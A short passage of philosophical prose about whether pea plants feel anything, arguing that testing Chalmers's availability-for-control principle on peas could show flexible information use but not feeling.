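The question of whether peas feel anything can't be left out in the same way, because it isn't about a word. Researchers could apply Chalmers's principle by testing whether information about the fan is available to control many different responses, such as root growth and leaf movement as well as the direction of the stem. But he proposed the principle for humans, other primates and similarly familiar systems. A positive result would show that peas use information more flexibly than most people think. It would be evidence that they feel something only if the principle also holds for plants, which the experiment could not test.
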